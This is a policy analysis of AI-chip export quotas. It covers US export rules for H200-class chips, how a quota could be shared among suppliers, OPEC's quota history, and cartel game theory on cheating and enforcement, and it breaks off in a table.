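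This kind of ceiling also rises as the buyer's own chips improve. If Chinese chips improved by 30% a year, an allowance tied to their performance would be 2.2 times its original size after three years. A fixed TPP ceiling would not have grown, while a fixed number of the best chips would provide 4.3 times the computing power. Suppliers can accept the moving ceiling more easily because they give up sales only where the buyer lacks a good substitute. But it does not hold the buyer's total computing power at any particular level, which is the purpose of a security quota.

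### The AI Diffusion Rule's country ceilings

American officials have tried or considered four designs since January 2025:

| Design | Unit | Ceiling | Period | Main exemptions | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | TPP | 790 million per country | 2025 to 2027 | 18 allies, approved data-centre companies, small orders | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | TPP, for each product | 50% of shipments for use in the United States | From first US shipment to licence application | None for small orders | No repeal announced by early December 2026, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
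| Cap per Chinese customer, early 2026 | Chips | 75,000 H200s and MI325s together | None reported | None reported | Appeared in licences for ten companies |
| Tiered draft, March 2026 | Size of purchase | Stricter conditions for larger purchases | None reported | Lighter treatment of small purchases | Probably withdrawn in March 2026 |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most elaborate. It let eighteen close allies buy almost freely and kept the existing restrictions on China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Each remaining country could import up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, in total over three years. A government could double its country's limit by reaching a security agreement with Washington.

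Several kinds of shipment did not count towards that figure. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists an exception for small orders and two classes of approved data-centre operator. The small-order exception let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty such buyers could have imported more in one year than their country's basic three-year allocation.

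Approved operators had larger allowances still. A "national validated end user" could build up about 5 billion TPP in a country by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s and more than six times the country's basic allocation. A "universal validated end user", a category meant for the big cloud companies of the United States and its allies, could instead place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one of these countries, so its allowance would have grown with the company.

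The country ceilings therefore mattered most to countries where no company had won approval. That may have been intentional, since a small basic allocation gave companies a reason to accept American security conditions in exchange for a bigger one. But in a quota agreement, exemptions on this scale would make the headline total almost meaningless unless members counted the exempt shipments too.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule that Congress could review. The planned repeal was not yet reviewable, because the department had not taken the steps needed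 to carry it out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the ceilings in a rule on remote access to chips that it published on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Until then, a foreign government that relied on the published regulations would have found ceilings that no American official applied.

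### Half of American sales

In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications for licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is just below both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit these limits, the way it designed the H20 to fit earlier ones.

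The ceiling for each product is half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) compares shipments of the product, while the operative text compares their total TPP. Both methods give the same limit for a single chip with a fixed specification, so the H200's ceiling can be stated as one chip for China for every two shipped for use in the United States.

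The base runs from the first American shipment to the date of the licence application, so the ceiling is a running total rather than a yearly allowance. It rises only if Americans buy more of an ageing chip, and they are buying very few. Using Epoch AI's data, IFP estimates that combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia could still raise its ceiling by discounting old chips in the United States, where each extra 100,000 sold would allow another 50,000 to go to China.

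The same percentage would be much more generous for a newer product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that applying the formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, could permit sales of 2.5 million of them in 2027. Officials can therefore make the total much larger by adding one product to the list, even if the formula stays the same.

The rule's supply conditions could also limit exports more than the percentage does. An exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. IFP finds little public evidence that selling existing stocks of H200s would break these conditions, because American demand for new H200s was weak at current prices. It does find evidence that making more H200s would break them.

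IFP's argument depends on memory. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 needs eight of the same type, so if the supply of stacks is fixed, each extra H200 reduces B200 production by three quarters of a chip. China gains 1,979 trillion operations per second, and American customers lose 0.75 × 4,500, or about 3,375 trillion, which is 1.7 times as much. This is the extreme case, and the ratio would fall if memory makers could expand production. They had little room to do so in 2026 because all three had sold out their output for the year.

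CFR concludes that applying the rule strictly would probably block most or all exports, while applying it loosely would defeat its purpose. That seems right for newly made chips but too strong for those already in the warehouse. The 50% limit is also not absolute. An application that fails to meet it goes back to the old presumption of denial, and CNAS notes that the administration could still approve exports above the limit or change the rule at any time.

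### Testing the two-million estimate

Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said the rule would allow China "about two million advanced AI chips like the H200", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes sales by model in enough detail to check this directly, so every estimate of the ceiling starts from outside data.

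Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. CNAS assumes that 2 million of these were H200s and that 85% of those, or 1.7 million, went to American users. Half of that gives a ceiling of 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. IFP assumes slightly more H200s but an American share of only 75%, which gives a ceiling of 787,500 H200s, plus 29,600 MI325Xs. It thinks the rule is likely to allow at most about a million chips.

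CNAS's share is the better assumption. The 75% is America's share of the world's AI computing power, including China's, but Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China during those years. CFR arrives at a million H200s because it treats Nvidia's estimated 2 million as sales to the United States alone, whereas CNAS and IFP use about the same figure for the whole world. A ceiling of about 850,000 is therefore more likely, though it could easily be 100,000 higher or lower depending on how many H200s Nvidia actually sold.

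Khan's two million is more than double that, so it can't refer to H200s alone. It is plausible if H100s count too, because they also meet the rule's technical limits. Half of 85% of 4.3 million is 1.8 million chips. CNAS puts the ceiling for all the newly eligible chips, including other AMD models, at the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

Khan's estimate is thus a reasonable upper limit on what the rule's text allows, but a poor forecast of sales. CNAS expected the administration to license only the H200 and MI325X, the two eligible chips on which it had arranged to collect a 25% fee. Nvidia also had only about 700,000 H200s in stock when the rule came out.

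### A cap for each customer, and a draft with tiers

Soon after the rule, officials considered also limiting each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips. Particle's *U.S. Weighs 75,000-Unit Cap on China AI Chips*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that AMD's MI325 would have counted towards the same cap and that total exports could still have approached a million. The cap would mainly have affected the largest companies, which wanted far more than 75,000 each.

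Because the cap is set in chips, a customer could get more computing power by choosing the more powerful model. At their published speeds, 75,000 H200s total about 1.19 billion TPP and 75,000 MI325Xs about 1.57 billion, or 32% more. AMD might have used this advantage to win orders from Nvidia. A cap of 1.19 billion TPP per customer would have removed it.

BIS never published the cap as a general rule, but the number appeared in its licences. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. That allows 750,000 in total, which is below every estimate of the 50% ceiling. The government could raise the total without changing the per-company cap by approving another company.

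The draft rule reported in March 2026 was meant to replace the Diffusion Rule with tiers that set stricter conditions for larger purchases. Tiers determine how closely officials examine an order, and they limit the total only if officials turn some orders down. They also give buyers a reason to split a large order into several that each fall just below a tier boundary.

BIS probably withdrew the draft. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a blog that follows federal regulation, reports that BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February. On 13 March the White House's regulatory office announced that BIS had withdrawn it. BIS had described that rule as the replacement for parts of the Diffusion Rule, which suggests it was the same draft, but officials did not confirm the connection.

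### When the buyer refuses

A ceiling affects imports only if the buyer's government would let in more than the ceiling allows. China's did not. The limits on H200 sales in 2026 were roughly these:

| Limit | H200s |
|---|---|
| Orders by Chinese companies | More than 2 million |
| Nvidia's stock, including new production to March | Up to about 950,000 |
| The 50% ceiling | About 790,000 to 850,000 |
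| Reported American licences | 750,000 |
| Purchases Beijing was reportedly ready to approve | Fewer than 200,000 |

Sales cannot exceed the smallest of these numbers. If Beijing's limit was as low as reported, Washington could have set its own anywhere from 200,000 to 2 million without changing how many chips China officially let in.

Beijing had already done this in August 2025, when it told companies to stop buying H20s shortly after Washington had allowed sales to resume. Nvidia had by then promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips. It halted production, and unfinished chips sat unused at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

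Beijing's instructions on the H200 were informal and easy to reverse. CNAS reports that customs officials told shipping agents the chips could not enter China, while companies were told not to buy them "unless necessary". Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that officials had also discussed making companies buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with every H200. They wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and avoid depending on American technology. Engadget reports that they also feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States before delivery so that the US government could collect its fee.

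Nvidia had planned first deliveries of 40,000 to 80,000 chips for February. In May the ten licensed companies still had none, having held back after guidance from Beijing. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, CNA reports, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland.

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, which were in Hong Kong only because permission was lacking. According to CNA's sources, the mainland asking price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by late October. Some buyers were getting small quantities through intermediaries.

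Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from China in the quarter to October from all licensed Hopper chips, including the H200. Even if every chip was an H200 sold at $27,000, Nvidia would have sold only about 89,000, a tenth of the likely ceiling. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, and Nvidia has not explained the difference.

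On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had already refused most deliveries by then. The low sales of 2026 are therefore not evidence that the American ceiling works.

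The stock in Hong Kong also exposes a weakness in where and when the rule counts chips. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips should already count as exports and take up about 70% of the ceiling, although almost nobody in China can use them. If Beijing changed its policy, they could reach Chinese data centres within weeks, and the ceiling would not stop them because they had already been counted. A yearly limit on deliveries to data centres, with unused allowances expiring each year, would prevent such a surge, but the suppliers would have to track each chip well past the border.

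## Dividing the total among the suppliers

Suppliers that agree on a single total have to bargain over shares, because every chip added to one company's share comes out of another's. Nvidia and AMD did not have to do this under the US rule of January 2026, which ties the ceiling for each chip to its maker's own American sales.

### Five ways to divide a quota

Suppose three suppliers agree to export a combined total of no more than 800,000 equally powerful chips next year. Supplier A is large and growing slowly, B is growing faster, and C is small but expects to triple its sales.

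| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports last year | 800,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected exports next year without a quota | 840,000 | 210,000 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Production capacity next year | 900,000 | 360,000 | 240,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Profit per chip | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | |

The next table shows what each supplier would get, with the change from its expected exports in brackets.

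| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales | 640,000 (−24%) | 120,000 (−43%) | 40,000 (−73%) |
| Capacity | 480,000 (−43%) | 192,000 (−9%) | 128,000 (−15%) |
| Equal percentage cuts | 560,000 (−33%) | 140,000 (−33%) | 100,000 (−33%) |
| Auction | 800,000 (−5%) | 0 (−100%) | 0 (−100%) |
| Past sales with compensation | 640,000, pays $0.88 billion | 120,000, receives $0.35 billion | 40,000, receives $0.53 billion |

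Past sales are easy to check, but dividing the total by them keeps market shares at their past levels, which hurts C most. Dividing it by capacity favours B and C, which have more idle capacity for their size. Whether equal cuts are fair depends on what the cuts start from. If they start from forecasts, C can double its forecast to 300,000 and receive about 178,000 chips, more than it expected to sell without a quota.

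In an auction, A can outbid the others because it earns the most on each chip. It has to pay slightly more than B's $12,000 profit per chip, or about $9.6 billion in total, which goes to whoever runs the auction. With tradable rights, the suppliers keep that money. If they start with shares based on past sales and A buys B's and C's rights at $15,000 per chip, all three earn more than they would by using their own rights. B, for example, gets $1.8 billion instead of $1.44 billion. But B and C then have no export business left, and C may not want to give up future export sales for one year of higher profit.

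Compensation evens out the suppliers' losses through payments, without changing their shares. With the payments in the table, each supplier loses the same 29% of its expected profit, if prices don't change. But nobody can audit profits on sales that never happened. Companies that paid competitors not to sell would also risk prosecution, so governments would probably have to make the payments.

A would vote for past sales or trading, and B and C for capacity. Equal cuts are the obvious compromise, but the members would still argue over the baseline, the figure from which each makes its cut.

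### Why chip shares are hard to fix

A baseline for chips would go out of date quickly. If the three suppliers grew at the same rates for a second year, C would make 28% of all exports in a market without quotas, but the past-sales rule would still give it 5%. New companies have no past sales. The members could set aside 40,000 chips for them, which would reduce A's allowance by 32,000 under that rule. But an established supplier could then buy start-ups to get their allowances.

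A bigger problem is whether to count chips that cloud companies make for themselves. By the estimates for the last quarter of 2025, if these chips count as past sales, Nvidia would get about 65.5% of a quota measured in H100-equivalents and Google about 21.6%. If only sales to outsiders count, Nvidia would get about 89.2% and Google nothing, just as it begins to sell TPUs. Google would do best if the members counted chips for its own use when setting the shares but not when adding up exports.

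Capacity is also hard to define for companies that own no factories. Nvidia, AMD and Google depend on TSMC's production lines and on the same three memory makers, so their capacity consists of orders and reservations. To claim a larger share, a designer could reserve more than it needs, which would take production away from its competitors. TSMC's order book would at least provide a check on these claims, if TSMC agreed to open it.

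### How OPEC set its shares

OPEC has divided its oil output into national quotas since March 1982, when demand for oil was falling. The petroleum engineer Rafael Sandrea writes in *OPEC's challenge* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003) that the members agreed on a ceiling of 18 million barrels a day, slightly more than they were producing, and gave each country a quota for three months.

In 1986 the members looked for a lasting formula but never agreed on one. They considered eight criteria: reserves, capacity, past production, domestic consumption, production costs, dependence on oil exports, population and foreign debt. Each had its opponents. Many countries treated their reserves as a state secret. Using capacity would have favoured members rich enough to keep some of it idle, and using past production encouraged everyone to pump more while demand was high. Allowing for debt would have rewarded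 bad financial management.

Sharma and Troutt (1997) found that the quotas OPEC's members negotiated from 1982 to 1990 seemed to give most weight to reserves and capacity. Members therefore had a reason to report more of both. OPEC's declared reserves rose by 80% during the 1980s, and Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela roughly tripled theirs. Sandrea attributes many of these increases to members seeking larger quotas and concludes that they made reserves useless as a basis for setting shares.

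He proposed a formula based on capacity, with a bonus for new discoveries:

Quota = capacity share × (ceiling − all members' bonuses) + own bonus

Each country would prove its capacity by producing at full rate for thirty days a year. The formula subtracts the bonuses from the ceiling first, so all members give up quota for them in proportion to their capacity. A chip agreement could use the same method to make room for new suppliers without raising the total.

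OPEC changed its members' shares in September 1993, raising the quotas of Qatar, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Iran and lowering everyone else's. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, the negotiations were so painful that the members did not change the new shares for almost ten years. Chip suppliers could not wait that long, because at the recent rate the performance of the best chips would double about seven times in ten years.

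### The price war of 1985-86

In the early years, Saudi Arabia made up for the others' overproduction by cutting its own output. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) shows that every member cut production by at least 20% between 1979 and 1985, but Saudi Arabia cut by more than 60%. If A did the same among the chip suppliers and let B and C export all they wanted, it would have 440,000 chips left to sell, 48% fewer than it expected.

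Saudi Arabia gave up the role in 1985. From August of that year to mid-1986, OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day, or 25%, and Saudi Arabia accounted for more than half of the increase. The price of oil fell by more than half, to about $12 a barrel. Saudi Arabia lost little revenue because it sold so much more oil, but OPEC's total revenue fell sharply.

Sandrea blames the collapse mainly on members that exceeded their quotas, while Gately blames the decision by Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours to win back market share. The explanations are compatible, because the more other members overproduced, the more Saudi Arabia had to cut to support the price, until it stopped cutting.

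In August 1986 OPEC's members agreed in Geneva to restrict output again. Gately expected the agreement to succeed because at $12 a barrel even Saudi Arabia would lose revenue by continuing the price war. The price collapse hurt the overproducers, but it also showed that Saudi Arabia, the largest member, would not keep cutting its own output indefinitely to offset theirs.

### Did the quotas restrain anyone?

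The political scientist Jeff Colgan tested in 2014 whether OPEC's quotas affected how much its members produced, and found little sign that they did. Using monthly figures for 1982 to 2009, he found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. The nine main members produced 10% more than their quotas on average, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the month-to-month variation in these members' production.

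Colgan also looked for restraint that might not show up in monthly figures. He compared how quickly 42 oil-producing countries used up their reserves between 1980 and 2010. OPEC members did so more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for investment risk, reserves per person, war and sanctions. In another test, countries' production grew about as fast in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before.

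Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts the test on joining, which Colgan adapted from research on the WTO, because countries may join OPEC and the WTO for different reasons. He also thinks overproduction proves little, since OPEC can set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them. He finds the monthly comparison more persuasive. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that itself calls OPEC more a political club than an effective cartel, points out that producers cannot easily change their output quickly. A member might therefore obey a new quota too slowly for the monthly figures to show it.

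In a reply that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan says there is "no good evidence" that OPEC is a cartel. This leaves open whether Saudi Arabia influences the market by itself, and Colgan's own figures are slight evidence that it does.

*OPEC – What Difference has it Made?*, by Fattouh and Mahadeva, concludes that OPEC's power over prices varies with market conditions and that no single model fits its behaviour. Sandrea thinks the quotas "never worked", but still credits OPEC with keeping prices between $22 and $28 a barrel for most of 2001 and 2002. OPEC can therefore affect the price even when many members ignore their quotas, provided that a large member holds back its output. Influencing the price may be enough for a cartel, but a chip quota adopted for security has to limit the total exported.

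### Paying back overproduction

OPEC now sets quotas together with Russia and other allies, a group known as OPEC+. Members that exceed their quotas are supposed to make up for it with extra cuts later, which OPEC+ calls compensation.

Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) gives the schedule of extra cuts that Iraq, the UAE, Kazakhstan and Oman submitted. The cuts were to grow from 267,000 barrels a day in December 2025 to 829,000 in June 2026, when Kazakhstan would account for 669,000. If Kazakhstan's quota stayed at its early 2026 level, that would have left it with about 900,000 barrels a day, roughly half of what it produced in November 2025.

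Kazakhstan was unlikely to make such a cut. Its production had grown because a Chevron-led consortium expanded the Tengiz field, and its energy minister admitted in October 2025 that the country could not yet keep to the schedule. Output fell by about 230,000 barrels a day that December, but OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026) attributes this to bad weather and a drone attack on an export terminal.

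The four countries soon had to submit another schedule. The monthly figures in Fakti's *OPEC+ countries will compensate for 3.797 million barrels per day* (2026) imply that the cuts due from March to June rose by about a fifth, which suggests the countries had fallen further behind. War then closed the Strait of Hormuz and held back Gulf exports far more than any quota had, so the low output in much of 2026 is not evidence of compliance.

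### Members that outgrow their quotas

The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. The National's *No more quotas* (2026) reports that the country had raised its capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, under a $150 billion spending plan. Its quota of 3.4 million left about 30% of that capacity idle. With the Strait of Hormuz closed, the announcement hardly moved the oil price, so the UAE could leave without causing an immediate price war.

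OPEC also lost Indonesia, Qatar and Ecuador between 2016 and 2020, and Angola in 2024 after a dispute over its quota, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review* (2026). Declining capacity can also cause these disputes, just as growth can. Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks*, note that capacity has declined in some African member countries, which would lose from a switch to capacity-based shares.

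OPEC+ is making that switch anyway. It hired the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton to estimate how much most members can sustainably produce. Of the three countries under US sanctions, Russia and Venezuela were examined by other assessors, and Iran used its own data. On 29 November 2026 ministers accepted the results as the reference for baselines in 2027. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) reports that they postponed the decision on production levels until June and gave members that wanted to discuss their assessments until the end of March.

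The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million. Iraqi officials argue that sanctions and war kept the country from developing its fields, so a rule based on capacity penalises it twice. Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash* (2026) cites a senior Iraqi official who said that Saudi Arabia had rejected the request, and reports that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership. Iraq's oil ministry denied this the same day.

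An outside assessment makes it harder to exaggerate capacity, but it also gives members a reason to build more. Enterprise, an Egyptian business publication, points out that if a future quota depends on verified capacity, a producer should start investing now. Members could then spend billions on capacity that the quota forbids them to use.

### What applies to chips

The UAE's departure from OPEC is the most direct warning for a chip agreement. Suppliers that grow quickly will want shares based on what they can make next year, and they will need the agreement less as they become more successful. A chip agreement would have fewer members than OPEC, which would make bargaining easier but each departure more serious. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35% to 31%, according to US government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could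 fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Nvidia's departure would remove about two-thirds of the computing power that the five largest designers ship.

A chip supplier loses more by delaying sales than an oil producer does. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, and Gately estimated that most Persian Gulf producers could keep pumping at their 1985 rate for more than a century. Chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives, so if Nvidia held some back to make room for its competitors, it could not count on selling them at a similar price in a few years.

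Nvidia would also find it harder than Saudi Arabia to flood the market. Saudi Arabia keeps spare capacity that it can start using within thirty days, while Nvidia has to book foundry lines and memory well in advance.

Cutting later exports to make up for an excess also works less well for chips than for oil. Refineries soon use up an extra barrel of oil, but an extra chip keeps running for years. If C ships 10,000 chips too many this year and 10,000 fewer next year, its customers still gain a year of computing on 10,000 extra chips.

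OPEC's weakest point is that it cannot force sovereign states to comply with its quotas. Sandrea contrasts OPEC with the Texas Railroad Commission, the state agency that rationed oil production in Texas. When producers in East Texas ignored the limits in the early 1930s, the governor imposed martial law on several counties and temporarily shut down their production. Washington has similar power over American chip designers, so compliance is less of a problem among them, but it does not have that power over Huawei.

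## Keeping members within their shares

When no single authority can punish every member of a quota agreement, the suppliers have to enforce it themselves, mainly by threatening to stop cooperating. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if such threats make every member better off keeping its promise than breaking it.

### A market with three suppliers

Suppose three suppliers sell identical chips in one market. Each chip costs 20 to make, and the price is 100 minus the suppliers' total sales. Every year, all three decide at the same time how much to sell. If a supplier sells q and its two competitors sell R in total, it earns (80 − R − q) × q, which is highest when q = (80 − R)/2. When all three follow this rule, each sells 20 at a price of 40 and earns 400. This is the Cournot equilibrium, in which no supplier can earn more by changing only its own sales.

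The three suppliers would earn the most together by selling a total of 40. The price would then be 60, and each would sell 13.3 and earn 533. But if two of them keep to their shares, the third earns the most by selling 26.7. The price then falls to 46.7, and the third earns 711 while the other two earn 356 each.

Cheating therefore brings in an extra 178 in the first year. If the others respond by competing for good, the cheat then earns 400 a year instead of 533. Whether this loss deters it depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts today on one dollar of profit a year from now. The discount factor reflects interest, and also the chance that the agreement will have ended by then for some other reason. A member keeps its promise if

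quota profit/(1 − δ) ≥ cheating profit + δ × competitive profit/(1 − δ)

which is the same as

δ ≥ (cheating profit − quota profit)/(cheating profit − competitive profit)

For a total of 40, the minimum is (711 − 533)/(711 − 400), or about 0.57. For any total T below 60, the formula simplifies to 4(60 − T)/(180 − T).

| Total quota | Each member's profit | A lone cheat's profit | Minimum discount factor |
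|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 544 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 533 | 711 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 500 | 900 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,111 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 325 | 1,225 | Above 1, so impossible |

At a total of 20, members earn the same as they would without an agreement, so a return to competition would not punish cheating. Below 20, they earn less than if they had never signed. A security quota that cuts sales by more than two-thirds therefore needs either compulsion or compensation. To prevent cheating, compensation has to exceed the members' losses. With a total of 15, a payment of 75 a year would restore each member's earnings to 400, which might persuade it to sign. To keep a member with a discount factor of 0.9 from cheating, the payment would have to be about 158 a year and stop as soon as the member broke the agreement.

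The example assumes that the suppliers are identical, that demand never changes, that factories can make any quantity and that there are no outside suppliers. It also assumes that everyone learns at the end of each year what the others sold, and that there is no known final year. If there were one, members would have nothing to lose by cheating in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate the year before, and so on back to the start. Members could punish a cheat more harshly by flooding the market for a while. In theory, the threat of this could deter cheating even under a very strict quota, but it would not give profit-seeking suppliers a reason to join.

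Realistic discount factors for chips could be low. If a cheat wins a three-year contract before the others can respond, a yearly factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9³, or 0.73, which is too low to support a total of 30. Political risk also lowers the factor. If members see a 30% chance each year that some government will scrap the quota, their factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the strictest total they can sustain is about 38. The risk may well be higher, given how quickly the US government reversed its ban on H20 sales.

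### Secret deals with large buyers

Suppliers may not know how much the others are selling. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats this as the central problem of any cartel. Members can secretly cut prices to win customers, so the others have to find out who is cheating before they can punish anyone.

A supplier that secretly cuts prices is least likely to be caught if it sells to a few large buyers. If competitors have a 1% chance of hearing about any one price cut, a supplier that offers cuts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that offers them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. With ten customers, the number of Chinese companies that the United States reportedly licensed to buy H200s, the chance is under 10%. A sale of 75,000 chips is probably harder to hide than a small one, though, so the chance for each deal would be higher than 1%.

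Members who hear no reports of cheating can still look for unexplained losses of customers. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to working out whether a die is loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since that happens about 8% of the time with a fair die. Losing 40 of 100 is more suspicious because it happens only about 2% of the time. A chip supplier that competes for twenty large orders a year would need two and a half years to collect even fifty results.

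Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its competitors became suspicious. With three sellers, 30 regular buyers and a 90% chance that each buyer stays with its usual seller, a cheat could gain 11.7% of its average sales from each competitor. With 400 buyers it could gain only 2.8%. Competitors can detect smaller losses by pooling their records, though the cheat may be one of the firms supplying records.

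Stigler found some support for his theory in American steel prices from 1939. Among the eight product groups he compared, buyers got average discounts of 8.8% on cold-rolled strip, which had the least concentrated producers, and 3.2% on structural shapes, which had the most concentrated. According to the Labor Department survey he used, very large buyers also got bigger reductions. He thought his evidence was favourable but not strong.

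His preferred remedy is to fix each seller's share and inspect its output. A seller then has no reason to cut its price, because it isn't allowed to supply the extra demand. A chip quota already fixes shares, but it works only if inspectors can count the chips. His close second choice is to assign each buyer to one seller, so that any sale to another member's customer is a breach. That would suit a market with a few large buyers, though a supplier whose customers were growing slowly would soon want different ones.

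### Price wars without a cheat

Members may also be unable to tell cheating from weak demand. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models suppliers that see the market price but not their competitors' sales. In the three-supplier example, one supplier's cheating would lower the price from 60 to 46.7, but a fall in demand could do the same even if everyone kept to their quotas.

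In Green and Porter's model, suppliers keep each other within their quotas by agreeing on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then return to their quotas. They compete even though nobody has cheated, because someone would cheat if low prices had no consequences.

Such price wars can be long and frequent. Suppose the chance of a price below the trigger is 10% a year when everyone complies and 60% when one member cheats. With a discount factor of 0.9, a price war would have to last five years to deter cheating. On average, members would keep to their quotas for ten years and then compete for five, even if nobody cheated. Their average sales would be 46.7 instead of 40, so they would lose a third of the intended reduction.

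Cartel members accept the cost of a price war to protect later profits. Under a security quota, however, a price war releases the chips that members agreed to withhold, and buyers keep using them after the war ends. Price is also a poor signal of cheating in the chip market. H200 prices in mainland China rose steeply while Chinese officials were holding up deliveries, so members watching the price could easily have missed substantial cheating.

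### Booms and full factories

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) argues that a boom makes cheating more tempting. A member that cheats takes its extra profit while demand is high but is punished later, when demand may be back to normal.

With three suppliers and a discount factor of 0.6, a supplier that cheats in a normal year gains 178 but loses future profits worth 200 today, so each supplier complies. If for one year the price is 120 minus total sales, the most profitable total rises to 50, and a supplier that cheats would gain 278, more than the 200 it would lose. The members would have to raise the total to about 54 to prevent cheating.

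Rotemberg and Saloner found the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement producers consistent with their model. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later study of American manufacturing, gives the model only partial support. It found little sign of price wars among concentrated industries in booms or recessions, though high-margin industries did behave more as the model predicts. The model also applies only to temporary booms. If members expect profits to grow by 20% every year, future cooperation becomes more valuable, and a discount factor of 0.6 works like one of 0.72.

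Full factories can prevent a supplier from taking advantage of a boom, but they also leave the others little capacity to punish it for cheating. Suppose each of the three suppliers can make at most 15 units. Without an agreement, they sell 45 in total and earn 525 each. Under a total quota of 40, a supplier that cheats can add only 1.7 units and gains 42, but a return to competition costs it only 8 a year. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain the quota therefore rises from 0.57 without capacity limits to 0.83 with them. The members would also be worse off under any total quota below 35 than with no agreement, unless they could sell the withheld chips elsewhere.

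Most quotas under discussion for AI chips limit sales to particular countries, so a supplier can cheat even when its factories are full, by diverting chips from permitted customers to restricted ones. This could have brought in an extra $8,000 to $10,000 per H200, based on the Institute for Progress's price figures.

### Unequal members, and more of them

The suppliers of AI chips are far from equal. Suppose A can make as much as it likes, while B and C can each make at most 10. Without an agreement, A sells 30 and earns 900, and B and C sell 10 and earn 300 each. If the three agree on a total of 40, small changes in their shares determine who is most tempted to cheat:

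| A's quota | B's and C's quotas | Minimum discount factor for A | Minimum for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 each | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 23.5 | 8.25 each | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 23 | 8.5 each | 0.78 | 0.53 |

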